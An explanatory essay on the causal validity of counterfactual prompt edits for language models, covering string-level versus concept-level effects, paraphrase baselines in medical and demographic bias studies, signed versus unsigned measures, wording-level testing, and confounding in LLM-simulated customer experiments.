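# Do counterfactual prompts give valid causal estimates for language models and for multi-step agent runs?

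## What does a counterfactual prompt measure, and what would make the estimate valid?

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt with one element deliberately changed. The researcher runs the original and the copy through a language model, compares the outputs, and interprets any difference as the causal effect of that element. Researchers use the method to look for demographic bias (for example, by swapping the patient's gender in a medical question and checking whether the advice changes) and to test whether the reasoning a model writes out is related to its answer. The method requires few resources and works on any model that accepts text. It closely resembles a controlled experiment, but the extent to which it is one depends on what the researcher claims to have changed.

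### A language model as a rule from prompts to probabilities

Given a text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. It does this one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A neural network computes a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary, and the program samples one, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that ends the output. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers even when the program is working correctly. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes the process from prompt to output as a family of conditional distributions P(Y | X), with one distribution over outputs Y for each prompt X.

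Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At temperature 0 the program always picks the top token, and the model behaves, at least approximately, like a deterministic function. Beckers notes that different temperature settings produce different distributions and so are, in effect, different models.

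Researchers usually want to know how a prompt affects a property of the whole output rather than a particular token. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) defines effects on events in the space of output texts, such as "this text is about politics". In practice, the researcher picks a property and sets Y to 1 when the output has it and 0 otherwise. The average of Y is then the probability that an output has the property.

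Using a trained model to decide whether an output has the property can cause a problem if the model was trained on the same outputs it scores. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a case in which a clustering model trained on all the posts in a study also scores them. Each post's score then depends on what happened to every other post, which undermines the effect estimate. Developing the measure on one sample and estimating the effect on another avoids this.

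### The effect of an exact edit

A causal effect is the difference between the outcomes of two interventions, where an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of the value it would otherwise have taken. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, give the example of Zeus, a patient who gets a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the transplant, the transplant caused his death. They also insist on specifying both sides of the comparison, because "the causal effect of aspirin" has no clear meaning until we state the dose, how and for how long it is taken, and the alternative.

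For prompts, both sides are easy to name. Call the original text x and the edited text x′, and write do(prompt = x) for the act of giving the model exactly x. The string-level effect is

E[Y | do(prompt = x′)] − E[Y | do(prompt = x)]

where E[Y | …] is the average of Y over everything the model might output under that prompt.

Estimating this effect requires no adjustment for confounders, which are common causes of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a company searches its logs and finds that questions about women get the answer "visit a clinic" more often than questions about men. The questions about women may have involved different medical complaints, and that difference alone could produce the gap. An experimenter who writes both prompts avoids this problem, because nothing about any user influenced which text the model received.

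Beckers gives the formal version. The prompt is the only root variable in the system, meaning the only one without causes inside it, so the distribution of outputs observed after x is the same as the distribution that results from setting the prompt to x. By this argument, even logs would be enough if the analyst compared runs of two exact texts. Confounding arises when the analyst pools many different texts under the label "female".

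"Prompt" has to cover everything the network receives, including any hidden instructions that a company places before the user's text. The weights and settings also have to stay the same for both versions. If a researcher runs the originals on Monday and the edits on Wednesday, and the provider updates the model on Tuesday, the date becomes a confounder. Alternating between the two versions avoids this problem.

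### Four percentage points

Suppose a researcher gives a model a description of a 45-year-old male with three days of stomach pain and asks whether the patient should visit a clinic or wait at home. Over repeated runs, the model answers "visit a clinic" with an estimated probability of 0.62. The researcher then changes only the word "male" to "female", and the estimate rises to 0.66. The estimated string-level effect is four percentage points, which could reflect the patient's gender, the wording, an assumption the model added, or sampling error.

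Sampling error is the easiest to check. With n outputs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.66 × 0.34)/n. For n = 100, this is about 0.068, which is larger than the effect itself. The researcher would need roughly 1,100 outputs per prompt for a 95 per cent confidence interval around the four-point difference to exclude zero. If the answer is a single token and the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can read off both probabilities, with no sampling error for this pair of prompts.

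Suppose 0.62 and 0.66 are exact. The four-point effect is then real, but it is specific to the model's temperature setting. If the answer is one token with two options and the temperature was 1, halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.79, a gap of six points. At temperature 0, the model always answers "visit a clinic" to both prompts, so the gap is zero.

The other explanations are harder to separate because all of them are compatible with a real string-level effect. "Female" used as a noun sounds more clinical than "woman", and the model may respond to that difference in register. It may also respond simply because a token changed, which can be checked by comparing the edit with a neutral rewording. Or the outputs under the edited prompt may allow for a possible pregnancy, which the prompt never mentioned. Whether allowing for pregnancy counts as an effect of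 gender depends on what the researcher wanted to know. A hospital that asks how its triage tool treats women probably wants to include it, while someone testing whether the word alone biases the advice, with the medical facts held equal, wants to exclude it.

### From the string to the concept

The concept-level effect is the change caused by the property the edit represents, here the patient's gender, regardless of wording. Replacing do(prompt = x′) with do(gender = female) doesn't fully define this effect, because do(gender = female) doesn't specify a prompt. The new text might contain "female", "woman", a title and a surname, or a string of pronouns.

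Statisticians have met this problem in medicine. Hernán and Robins imagine a patient, Zeus, who would survive a heart transplant performed by one surgeon and die under another. "The effect of a heart transplant on Zeus" is then not well defined, because it depends on which version of the treatment he gets. The usual solution is to assume that there is only one version, which VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, describe as the "no-multiple-versions-of-treatment assumption". A weaker assumption, treatment variation irrelevance, also suffices. It allows several versions as long as they all lead to the same outcome. If "female" gives 0.66, "woman" gives 0.61 and a name gives 0.70 (invented numbers again), this condition fails, and there are three string-level effects rather than a single effect of gender.

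*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tokens changed by a counterfactual edit are easy to list, but the resulting change in meaning has not been precisely defined. The paper calls every such edit a compound treatment because it changes lexical and statistical features of the text along with the intended attribute. It takes three remedies from the older literature. A researcher can specify the intervention so tightly that its remaining versions all have the same effect, vary the wording and show that the effect remains stable, or estimate an average effect across versions and state the conditions under which that average is meaningful.

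Randomisation doesn't by itself make the concept-level reading valid. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, random assignment can secure ignorability (no confounding) and positivity (every unit had some chance of each treatment), but consistency still needs careful checking. Consistency is the assumption that the outcome observed under a treatment is the outcome the causal question was about. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* says that a properly executed randomised trial typically meets this assumption. But a pill can be much the same for every patient in a trial, whereas someone has to choose the words that express a concept, and that choice may affect the outcome.

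Work on text as a treatment has tried to state what else a concept-level claim needs. *CausaLM* (2020) estimates how much a concept in a text affects a classifier, and assumes that one can change that concept while leaving all others untouched. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) splits a text into the attribute of interest and everything else. The isolated effect is the effect of the attribute alone, taken over all possible variations of the other text. The natural effect also includes the effect of the other text that usually goes with the attribute. The hospital and the bias tester above wanted something close to these two quantities, but swapping one word in one question measures neither. Positivity is also a problem for the isolated effect, because a question about prostate pain has no sensible female version to compare.

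The property a writer intends can differ from the one readers perceive. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) defines a separate effect for each, and shows that the two effects are equal if readers perceive the intention correctly. In a prompt experiment, the researcher is the writer and the model is the reader. Suppose the researcher changes a patient from "male" to "female", but the prompt mentions the patient's "wife" two sentences later. The edited prompt may look like it contains a typing error, or like it describes a same-sex couple, when the researcher intended neither.

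### An average over prompts, and one particular output

Studies usually make the same edit in several hundred questions and report the average effect, which can differ from the effect on any one question. Hernán and Robins give an example of twenty of Zeus's relatives, ten of whom would die if all of them received a transplant and ten if none did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Similarly, in a set of medical questions, a gender edit could raise the probability of "visit a clinic" for chest pain and lower it by the same amount for back pain, leaving an average effect of zero.

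The average also depends on which prompts are included. Park and Zhou consider prompts that ask for a politically progressive tone. When the comparison includes all prompts, such a request has almost no effect on the chance of a conservative text, because that chance was already negligible. When it includes only prompts that ask for political writing, conservative texts are no longer rare, so the same request can reduce their chance by more.

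A researcher can estimate the effect for a single question by running a language model on both versions of it a thousand times each. Nobody can do this with a patient like Zeus, who either gets the transplant or doesn't.

The invented example also shows why a claim about one output needs more than a pair of answers. If 0.62 and 0.66 are the exact probabilities, and one answer to each prompt is sampled independently, the two answers will differ about 46 per cent of the time. Two answers to the original prompt will differ about 47 per cent of the time. So if the original run returned "wait at home" and the edited run returned "visit a clinic", that pair alone is almost no evidence that changing the gender made the difference. To say what this particular output would have been under the other prompt, one has to decide how to treat the randomness in sampling, for instance by reusing the same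 random numbers, and researchers disagree about whether that is right.

### When the model acts

So far the model has received one text and returned one text. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, in a series of steps, reading the results of each step before taking the next. The environment is everything outside the model that its actions can read or change, such as files, websites and users. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

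Consider another invented case, in which a user asks an agent to book a clinic appointment this week.

1. The agent opens the user's calendar and finds Tuesday free.
2. It searches the clinic's website for Tuesday appointments, and the site returns none.
3. It tells the user that no appointment is available.

The run failed, and the second step looks like the culprit. The causal question about that step is how the probability of a booking would change if the agent had searched the whole week instead, with everything up to the end of step one as it was. Let Y be 1 if the run ends with a booking, h₁ the trace and the state of the environment after step one, a the Tuesday search and a′ the search of the whole week. The effect is

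E[Y | h₁, do(step 2 = a′)] − E[Y | h₁, do(step 2 = a)]

This has the same form as the string-level effect, but step three is no longer fixed. Under a′, the website returns a different page, and what the agent does next depends on that page. Replacing the search in the written record and leaving the last line unchanged would describe a run that never took place. Estimating the effect requires inserting a′ into a run at that point and letting the agent and the website continue from there.

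## Is the model reacting to the concept or to any change of wording?

In the stomach-pain example, the model's answer could have changed just because a token changed, regardless of what the token meant. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and left out those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They then made two edited copies of each question. In one, they swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she". In the other, they kept the gender and had a language model reword one sentence, changing about as many tokens as the swap did.

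They ran all three versions on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model's answer changed on 14.9 per cent of the questions (about 137) after the gender swap and on 14.1 per cent (about 130) after the rewording. A researcher who had run only the gender swap might have reported that the patient's gender changes one diagnosis in seven.

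With a 70-billion-parameter model of the same kind, the figures were 7.4 per cent for the gender swap and 6.0 per cent for rewording. That gap is statistically significant (p = 0.038). If the swap had no more effect than rewording, a gap this large would appear in about 4 per cent of such experiments. So the larger model does seem to respond to the gender swap in particular, but by much less than 7.4 per cent.

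### Why one changed word is several changes

Hernán and VanderWeele (2011), in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, give "prevention of obesity" as an example of a compound treatment, which is one that can be carried out in many ways. A patient's gender in a prompt is similar because it can be worded in many ways, which differ in tone and in how common they are in the model's training text.

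None of this would matter if treatment variation irrelevance held, meaning that different wordings of the same treatment had the same effect. But if a neutral rewording changes 14 per cent of a model's answers, we have little reason to expect "female" and "woman" to have the same effect.

Causal theorists disagree about how to describe the problem. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Judea Pearl argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, and that it holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects. Applied to prompts, this would mean that do(prompt = x′) is a well-defined intervention, and that the researcher errs by relabeling it do(gender = female). Under either description, researchers still have to find out how much of the measured effect comes from the wording.

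Yang and colleagues estimate the average effect of the particular edits in their data and compare it with the average effect of rewording. They don't try to separate gender from the words that express it.

### Building the paraphrase baseline

The comparison has four steps.

1. Measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes. This is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original into the edited prompt, divided by the length of the original.
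2. Have another language model (here GPT-5.2) reword the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. The rewording model gets up to 50 attempts, with feedback on how far off it was. If every attempt misses, use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the model under study on the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase.
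4. For each prompt, subtract the change that the paraphrase produced from the change that the targeted edit produced, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

The last step is a paired test. Some medical questions are such close calls that almost any edit will change the answer, and subtracting within each question keeps them from obscuring the comparison.

Matching the share of reworded tokens matters because bigger rewordings change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised that share from 5 to 60 per cent in tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent on one triage question and from 5 to 13 per cent on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the prompt would therefore make the swap's effect look small.

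However, the match covers only the number of tokens. A gender swap may change pronouns throughout a patient's description, while the MedQA paraphrase changes a single sentence. If a model is more sensitive to edits in some places than in others, the two edits can have different effects for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Measures of change

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes after an edit. It does not count changes in probability that leave the answer the same. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the case is not counted as a flip.

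Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two probability distributions directly. Let P be the distribution over answers for the original prompt, Q the distribution for the edited prompt, and M their average, ½(P + Q). Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. The move from 0.62 to 0.66 in the stomach-pain example gives about 0.001.

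Neither measure records which answer the model moved towards. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression coefficient. Each prompt i gets a code dᵢ, which is +1 if the edit changed a man to a woman and −1 if it changed a woman to a man. They then fit

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the log-odds of a chosen answer under the edited prompt minus its log-odds under the baseline version of the same prompt, and εᵢ is whatever is left over. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, β is half the difference between the average change for swaps to female and the average change for swaps to male. A tendency of any edit to push answers towards "yes" cancels out, because it affects both groups equally.

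They also use Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to Jensen-Shannon divergence but asymmetric, and two measures of how closely the answers to the original and edited prompts agree across the whole dataset.

### What remains after the comparison

Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) used the MedPerturb dataset to argue that changes of gender and style affect language models more than they affect medical experts. The dataset contains 100 patient descriptions, with three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The four edits are swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases ("maybe", "I think"), and adding colourful language ("really", exclamation marks).

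Yang and colleagues repeated this with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Four edits, three questions, five unsigned measures and two models make 120 tests. Because many tests produce some significant results by chance, they divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by 12 within each group of 12 tests. Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for the colourful edit on the smaller model. Neither gender edit differed significantly from rewording on any question for either model.

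Showing that an edit changes the answers more than rerunning the same prompt does is not enough, because a paraphrase may change them as much. Yang and colleagues also compared edits with reruns, drawing ten answers per prompt. Across 24 combinations of two models, four edits and three questions, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise in 14. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. The figure of 12 is somewhat inflated, because the two checks used different statistics and the paraphrase test was more demanding. Coupled sampling, which generates two outputs with the same random numbers, can't replace a paraphrase baseline either, because it removes chance differences between runs but not the effect of the wording.

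The choice of baseline can also affect the result. Yang and colleagues found that many of the style edits had significantly larger effects than adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each description. Most of those differences disappeared when the baseline was a paraphrase that changed a similar share of tokens. The effects of the gender edits were not significant against either baseline.

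Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles (Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles across 70 scenarios, again on both Llama models. Some raw effects were large. On the 70-billion-parameter model, changing the profile from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 contrasts changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase of matching size. This doesn't overturn Tamkin and colleagues' finding, which was about Claude 2.0.

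### Can the test detect a real effect?

A test that almost always returns "not significant" might be insensitive. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The answer flipped in 87 per cent of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 96 per cent on the 70B version, far above the paraphrase baseline. As a negative control, they kept the question about gender but made the patient one year older. On the smaller model, the difference from paraphrasing was not significant on four of the five measures and was borderline on the fifth (p = 0.046).

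However, the positive control is a very easy case. Passing it shows that the test isn't broken, but a bias in medical advice would probably have a far smaller effect.

Their experiment with Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, is more informative. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two models from Alibaba, 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. But it changed the models' answers only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the models were usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 in log-odds didn't change the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference from paraphrasing in how often Qwen3-8B's answers changed was no longer significant (p = 0.093), although the change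 in log-odds estimated by regression was still about −0.55.

Yang and colleagues also simulated the tests with effects of known size. The two divergences detected moderate effects reliably in most conditions, while the flip rate and the two agreement measures detected few of them. The agreement measures failed completely when the model had answered "yes" to 99 of 100 prompts. But each simulated effect was a random draw centred on zero, as likely to push an answer one way as the other. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how well the divergences detect a bias that pushes most answers in the same direction.

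### Equal flip rates with unequal effects

That gap matters because a consistent bias may not show up in the flip rate. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 triage questions and gets these hypothetical results.

| | Visit → wait | Wait → visit | Flip rate | Net change in "visit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 |
| Swap to female | 120 | 20 | 14% | −10 points |

The flip rates are identical, so a test comparing them would find no difference. But the swap reduces the number of patients sent to the clinic by 100, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged.

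Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't solve this because, for small changes, it is roughly proportional to the square of the change in log-odds, and squaring removes the sign. Suppose paraphrasing shifts each question's log-odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the gender swap causes the same kind of random shift but also lowers every question's log-odds by 0.2. The average squared shift is then 1.00 for the paraphrase and 1.04 for the swap. With 919 questions and normally distributed shifts, that difference is only about 0.6 standard errors, so a test would nearly always miss it. The average signed shifts differ by 0.2, or about 4.3 standard errors, which a test would nearly always detect.

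Changing gender can flip no more of a model's answers than paraphrasing does and still shift the answers in one direction. Bias-in-Bios is close to a real example of this.

All five measures in the MedPerturb tests are unsigned, even though its questions have an obvious direction (more clinic visits or fewer). The DiscrimEval tests are unsigned too, although its questions also have a direction. Yang and colleagues report a signed effect for DiscrimEval, a raw average of +1.00, but do not test it. They explain that their regression fits this benchmark less naturally because each profile is compared with a single reference rather than swapped in two opposite directions. However, they recorded the log-odds for the reference, the contrast and the paraphrase in every scenario, so a researcher could run a signed test by subtracting the paraphrase's log-odds from the contrast's and averaging the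 differences. Until someone reports such a test, the result of 0 out of 14 does not settle whether there is directional bias. A signed test is harder to define for MedQA because each question has its own four diagnoses, and a researcher would first have to choose a direction, such as towards the more serious diagnosis.

A signed test still needs a paraphrase baseline, because wording effects don't always cancel. Yang and colleagues also re-ran Q-Pain (Logé and colleagues, 2021), a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, on GPT-2 Large (2019). They compared the model's average probability of refusing treatment for 28 pairs of demographic groups. Five pairs differed significantly after correction. Paraphrasing alone also shifted the average significantly in all 28 comparisons at the uncorrected 5 per cent level, and in 18 after correction.

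In four of the five cases where the demographic difference was significant, the paraphrase effect was significant too. This doesn't prove that wording caused those four differences, since two significant effects can still differ in size or direction. A direct comparison in a separate regression is more convincing. The effect of changing a patient from white to Asian was −0.087 (p < 0.001) when the baseline was an added sentence, but −0.004 (p = 0.427) when it was a matched paraphrase.

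### What a null result leaves open

The baseline is neutral only to the extent that its paraphrases preserve meaning. In one MedPerturb description, a patient reports "a somewhat intense ache" after sneezing, which the paraphrase changes to "a fairly intense ache". Most readers would call these equivalent, but a clinician might read the second as slightly worse. If the model also treats it as worse, any resulting change in its answer has a legitimate medical reason but still counts as wording noise.

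This makes the test conservative, as Yang and colleagues point out. A gender effect has to exceed both the model's sensitivity to surface wording and its response to any accidental change of meaning in the paraphrase. Researchers are therefore less likely to report a bias that isn't there. But the test doesn't protect patients from a hospital that wants to declare its triage tool unbiased, because a careless paraphrase makes that result easier to get.

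Sample size adds to the uncertainty. In the MedQA result for the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap of 0.8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.272. If the estimate is roughly normal, this implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1.8 to +3.4. The data are compatible with no extra effect of gender, and also with gender changing three more answers in every hundred than paraphrasing does. To show that there is no important difference, a researcher should first decide how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were two points, for example, this result would not meet it, because the interval extends to +3.4.

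One flaw biases the results in the opposite direction, towards finding an effect of the concept. When an edit changed more than 20 per cent of the tokens, the rewording model made enough changes to hit its target in only 43 of 196 cases. An edit's effect more easily exceeds that of a milder paraphrase, so this flaw can't explain the null results for hesitant language. It may slightly exaggerate the one positive finding, for colourful language, although half of those paraphrases reached at least 97 per cent of their target. The gender edits were small, and 98 per cent of their paraphrases were within tolerance.

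### More wordings, not just more prompts

A study with 919 questions may express gender in very few ways. If the token "female" has an effect separate from that of the concept, that effect is present in every question that uses the token. Adding more such questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki et al., 2026) suggests how such an error could arise. Writers often specify "Black president" but usually write just "president" when the president is white. When a template compares "Black president" with "White president", the second phrase is therefore unusual, and the model may react to that rather than to race. A general paraphrase of the sentence wouldn't reveal this, because it would leave "White president" unchanged.

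Even a tiny edit can have a large effect of its own. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The probability of "yes" was about 0.87 for one wording and 0.95 for another. They describe the change as adding dots to Fisher's initials, but in the caption to their results, "great" also becomes "a great man".

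Such a difference will be statistically significant on standard tests once the sample is large enough. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), for example, pools the outputs from two prompts, reshuffles them many times, and counts how often the reshuffled groups differ as much as the original ones did. This is a sound test for a string-level effect, which the two questions about Fisher do have.

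Acharyya and colleagues propose a different test, in which the researcher estimates the probability of "yes" for several harmless rewordings of the original prompt and finds the one whose probability is closest to the edited prompt's. The edit counts as different only if the gap between those two exceeds a threshold. If rewordings of the stomach-pain question gave anything from 0.58 to 0.67, an edited prompt at 0.66 would not count. This keeps trivial differences from being reported as effects, but the test also can't detect a concept-level effect that stays inside the range of the rewordings, however many samples the researcher takes.

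Helm and Priebe (2026) show in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* that ordinary tests can fail badly when many prompts share a wording. They had ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families play 100 invented shoppers, each with traits such as age, gender and job. Every shopper read sentences such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and said whether they would be interested in the product. Helm and Priebe then split 50 sneaker sentences into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups described sneakers, so any preference was a false alarm.

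A valid test at the 5 per cent level should raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, gave false alarms in 31 to 72 per cent of trials for nine of the models. The tenth always answered "yes". The sign test assumes that the shoppers are independent, but they all read the same sentences. If the word "trainers" makes the model say "yes" more often, it does so for many shoppers at once, and the test counts that single effect as dozens of independent results.

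Their remedy is to treat each wording as the unit of evidence. For each pair of wordings, the researcher averages the difference between the two messages over all shoppers, then averages these differences over the pairs. The researcher then randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, recomputes the overall average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random averages at least as far from zero as the original average. On the sneaker data, this test gave false positives in 2 to 8 per cent of trials with 50 shoppers.

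The equations in the paper don't quite match the experiment. They give both messages the same wording shift, which would cancel in the comparison and leave the sign test valid. The false alarms arise only if each message's wordings have their own shift, as the two groups of sneaker sentences do.

For a fixed number of model calls, adding wordings improved detection much more than adding repetitions. With 50 shoppers and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, using 5 wordings 20 times each detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 16 per cent of trials, while using 20 wordings 5 times each detected it in 67 per cent. Five wordings are too few for this test because they allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the exact two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Six wordings lower the minimum to about 0.031.

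A gender study could use this design. The researcher would write at least six word pairs, such as "male" and "female", "man" and "woman", or "Mr" and "Ms", use every pair in every question, and treat each pair's average effect as one observation. If the effects agree in direction, they are better evidence that the model is reacting to the concept of gender than any number of questions that all use "female". They still wouldn't show that the effect is the same for every possible wording.

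### How far the results carry over to newer models

Yang and colleagues' experiments cover GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All are older or much smaller than the strongest models of 2026, and as of October 2026 it is hard to find a replication on those stronger models. One obstacle is that their way of computing Jensen-Shannon divergence requires the model's token probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide. A researcher can estimate the probabilities by sampling each prompt many times, but this costs more.

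Model size alone doesn't predict how a model will respond to an edit. On MedQA, the 70-billion-parameter model changed about half as many answers as the smaller one after either kind of edit, but its gender effect was easier to distinguish from the paraphrase baseline. On MedPerturb, the larger Llama model showed no significant effect of any edit. Helm and Priebe found that even the direction of an effect can depend on the model. Of two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Mistral's preferred sneakers and Qwen's preferred boots.

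Training may also matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning, improve a model's responses overall but widen the differences in quality between demographic groups. To attribute this to the demographic information, we would need to know that quality differences between rewordings that leave the demographics unchanged didn't widen as much.

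Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models, including newer and larger ones such as Qwen3.5 397B, and explains it by editing prompts. They used a threshold of 15 percentage points to select false claims about what an edit does, and 50 points to select true ones. A 50-point change is far larger than the 8-point difference between the two questions about Fisher, so the stricter threshold should exclude much of the wording noise. How much it excludes will depend on the model and the prompt, and a researcher can measure this by rewording the same prompts and counting how many of the rewordings also produce a 50-point change.

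## Does changing one stated fact leave everything else fixed?

Every prompt leaves most of the situation unstated, so changing one stated fact can also change what the model infers about the rest. If a researcher changes a patient's age from 45 to 75, the model may also answer as if the patient lives alone and takes several medicines. A paraphrase baseline can show that the model responds to more than a change of wording, but not that it responds only to the changed fact. A paraphrase keeps the facts the same, so it shouldn't change these inferences, and subtracting its effect leaves their influence in the estimate.

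### The price of cola and the kind of shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem when they simulated customers. They offered 40 grocery products to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. The prompt told the model that it was a customer in a grocery store, named the product and its price, and asked whether it would buy. They drew 50 answers at each price. They also asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans about the same products at random prices.

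The people bought less as the price rose, whereas the simulated customers bought most at middling prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

When asked in separate prompts to fill in facts that the scenario had omitted, the model reported at higher prices that the customer had paid more last time, that a competing brand cost more, and that the product would take longer to expire. But a price that an experimenter picks at random today can't change what the customer paid last time.

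In real shops the two prices do rise together, because an expensive shop charges more for both brands, so it is reasonable for a model trained on text about real shops to infer one from the other. That inference helps in guessing the rival's price, but it interferes with estimating what happens when one price changes and the shop stays the same. The model gave its answers about missing facts in different runs from its purchase decisions, so those answers don't prove that these assumptions caused the odd demand curve.

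### How a changed assumption distorts the estimate

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose the model's chance of buying a pack of cola depends on the price and on the kind of shop it assumes.

| | At $8 | At $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shop | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Expensive shop | 0.90 | 0.60 |

At $8, the model treats the shop as ordinary 90 per cent of the time, so its probability of buying is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.63. At $12, it treats the shop as ordinary only 25 per cent of the time, so the probability is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. The price rise therefore appears to lower the probability of buying by 13 points. If the mix of shops had stayed at 90 to 10, the probability at $12 would be 0.24, a drop of 39 points.

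Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the general form. Let A be the treatment and X everything about the simulated person that the prompt leaves out. The simulation estimates

E[Y | A = a] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] P(X = x | A = a)

whereas a randomised trial with people has P(X = x) in place of the last factor, because random assignment doesn't alter who the participants are. They call the resulting shift in the simulated population user drift, and they describe the bias as confounding.

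That is compatible with the earlier point that a string-level effect needs no adjustment for confounders. In the invented example, replacing "$8" with "$12" lowers the purchase rate by 13 points, and nothing confounds that comparison. The confounding is in the training data, where the kind of shop affects both prices and purchases. During the run, the assumed shop is a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. A company forecasting the behaviour of real customers needs the 39-point effect, while one auditing a shopping assistant that will see only the product and the price needs the 13-point effect, because that is how the assistant will behave.

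### Stating more of the scene

The obvious fix is to state the missing facts in the prompt. Gui and Toubia tried this by generating 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household size. The demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one. For Coca-Cola, they also set the price of a competing brand at $8.26, the regular price of the Coca-Cola pack. The simulated customers then always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than the competing brand, and never when it cost more.

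Real shoppers often don't know what the rival brand costs. Gui and Toubia attribute the sudden drop to focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information a question includes. Adding the rival's price therefore changes the question to one about a shopper who has just read that price, in a shop where it is $8.26. Averaging over many rival prices would smooth the curve, but the curve would no longer describe any particular shop, and every simulated shopper would still have read the rival's price.

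Gui and Toubia then used a panel of real people who had answered the same pricing questions along with many others. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, the simulated purchase rates missed the real ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding 15 more facts, including risk aversion, numeracy and personality traits, raised it to 19.3. Focalism may be the reason, as they suggest, but they added the facts in only one order, so their results can't show whether the error rose because the list was long or because of particular items on it.

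### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia point out that a prompt such as "The product is priced at $12" is ambiguous. It could introduce a question about what customers do when the price happens to be $12, or about what they do when an experimenter sets it to $12. The correct answers differ, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt. Their remedy, which they call unblinding, is to tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

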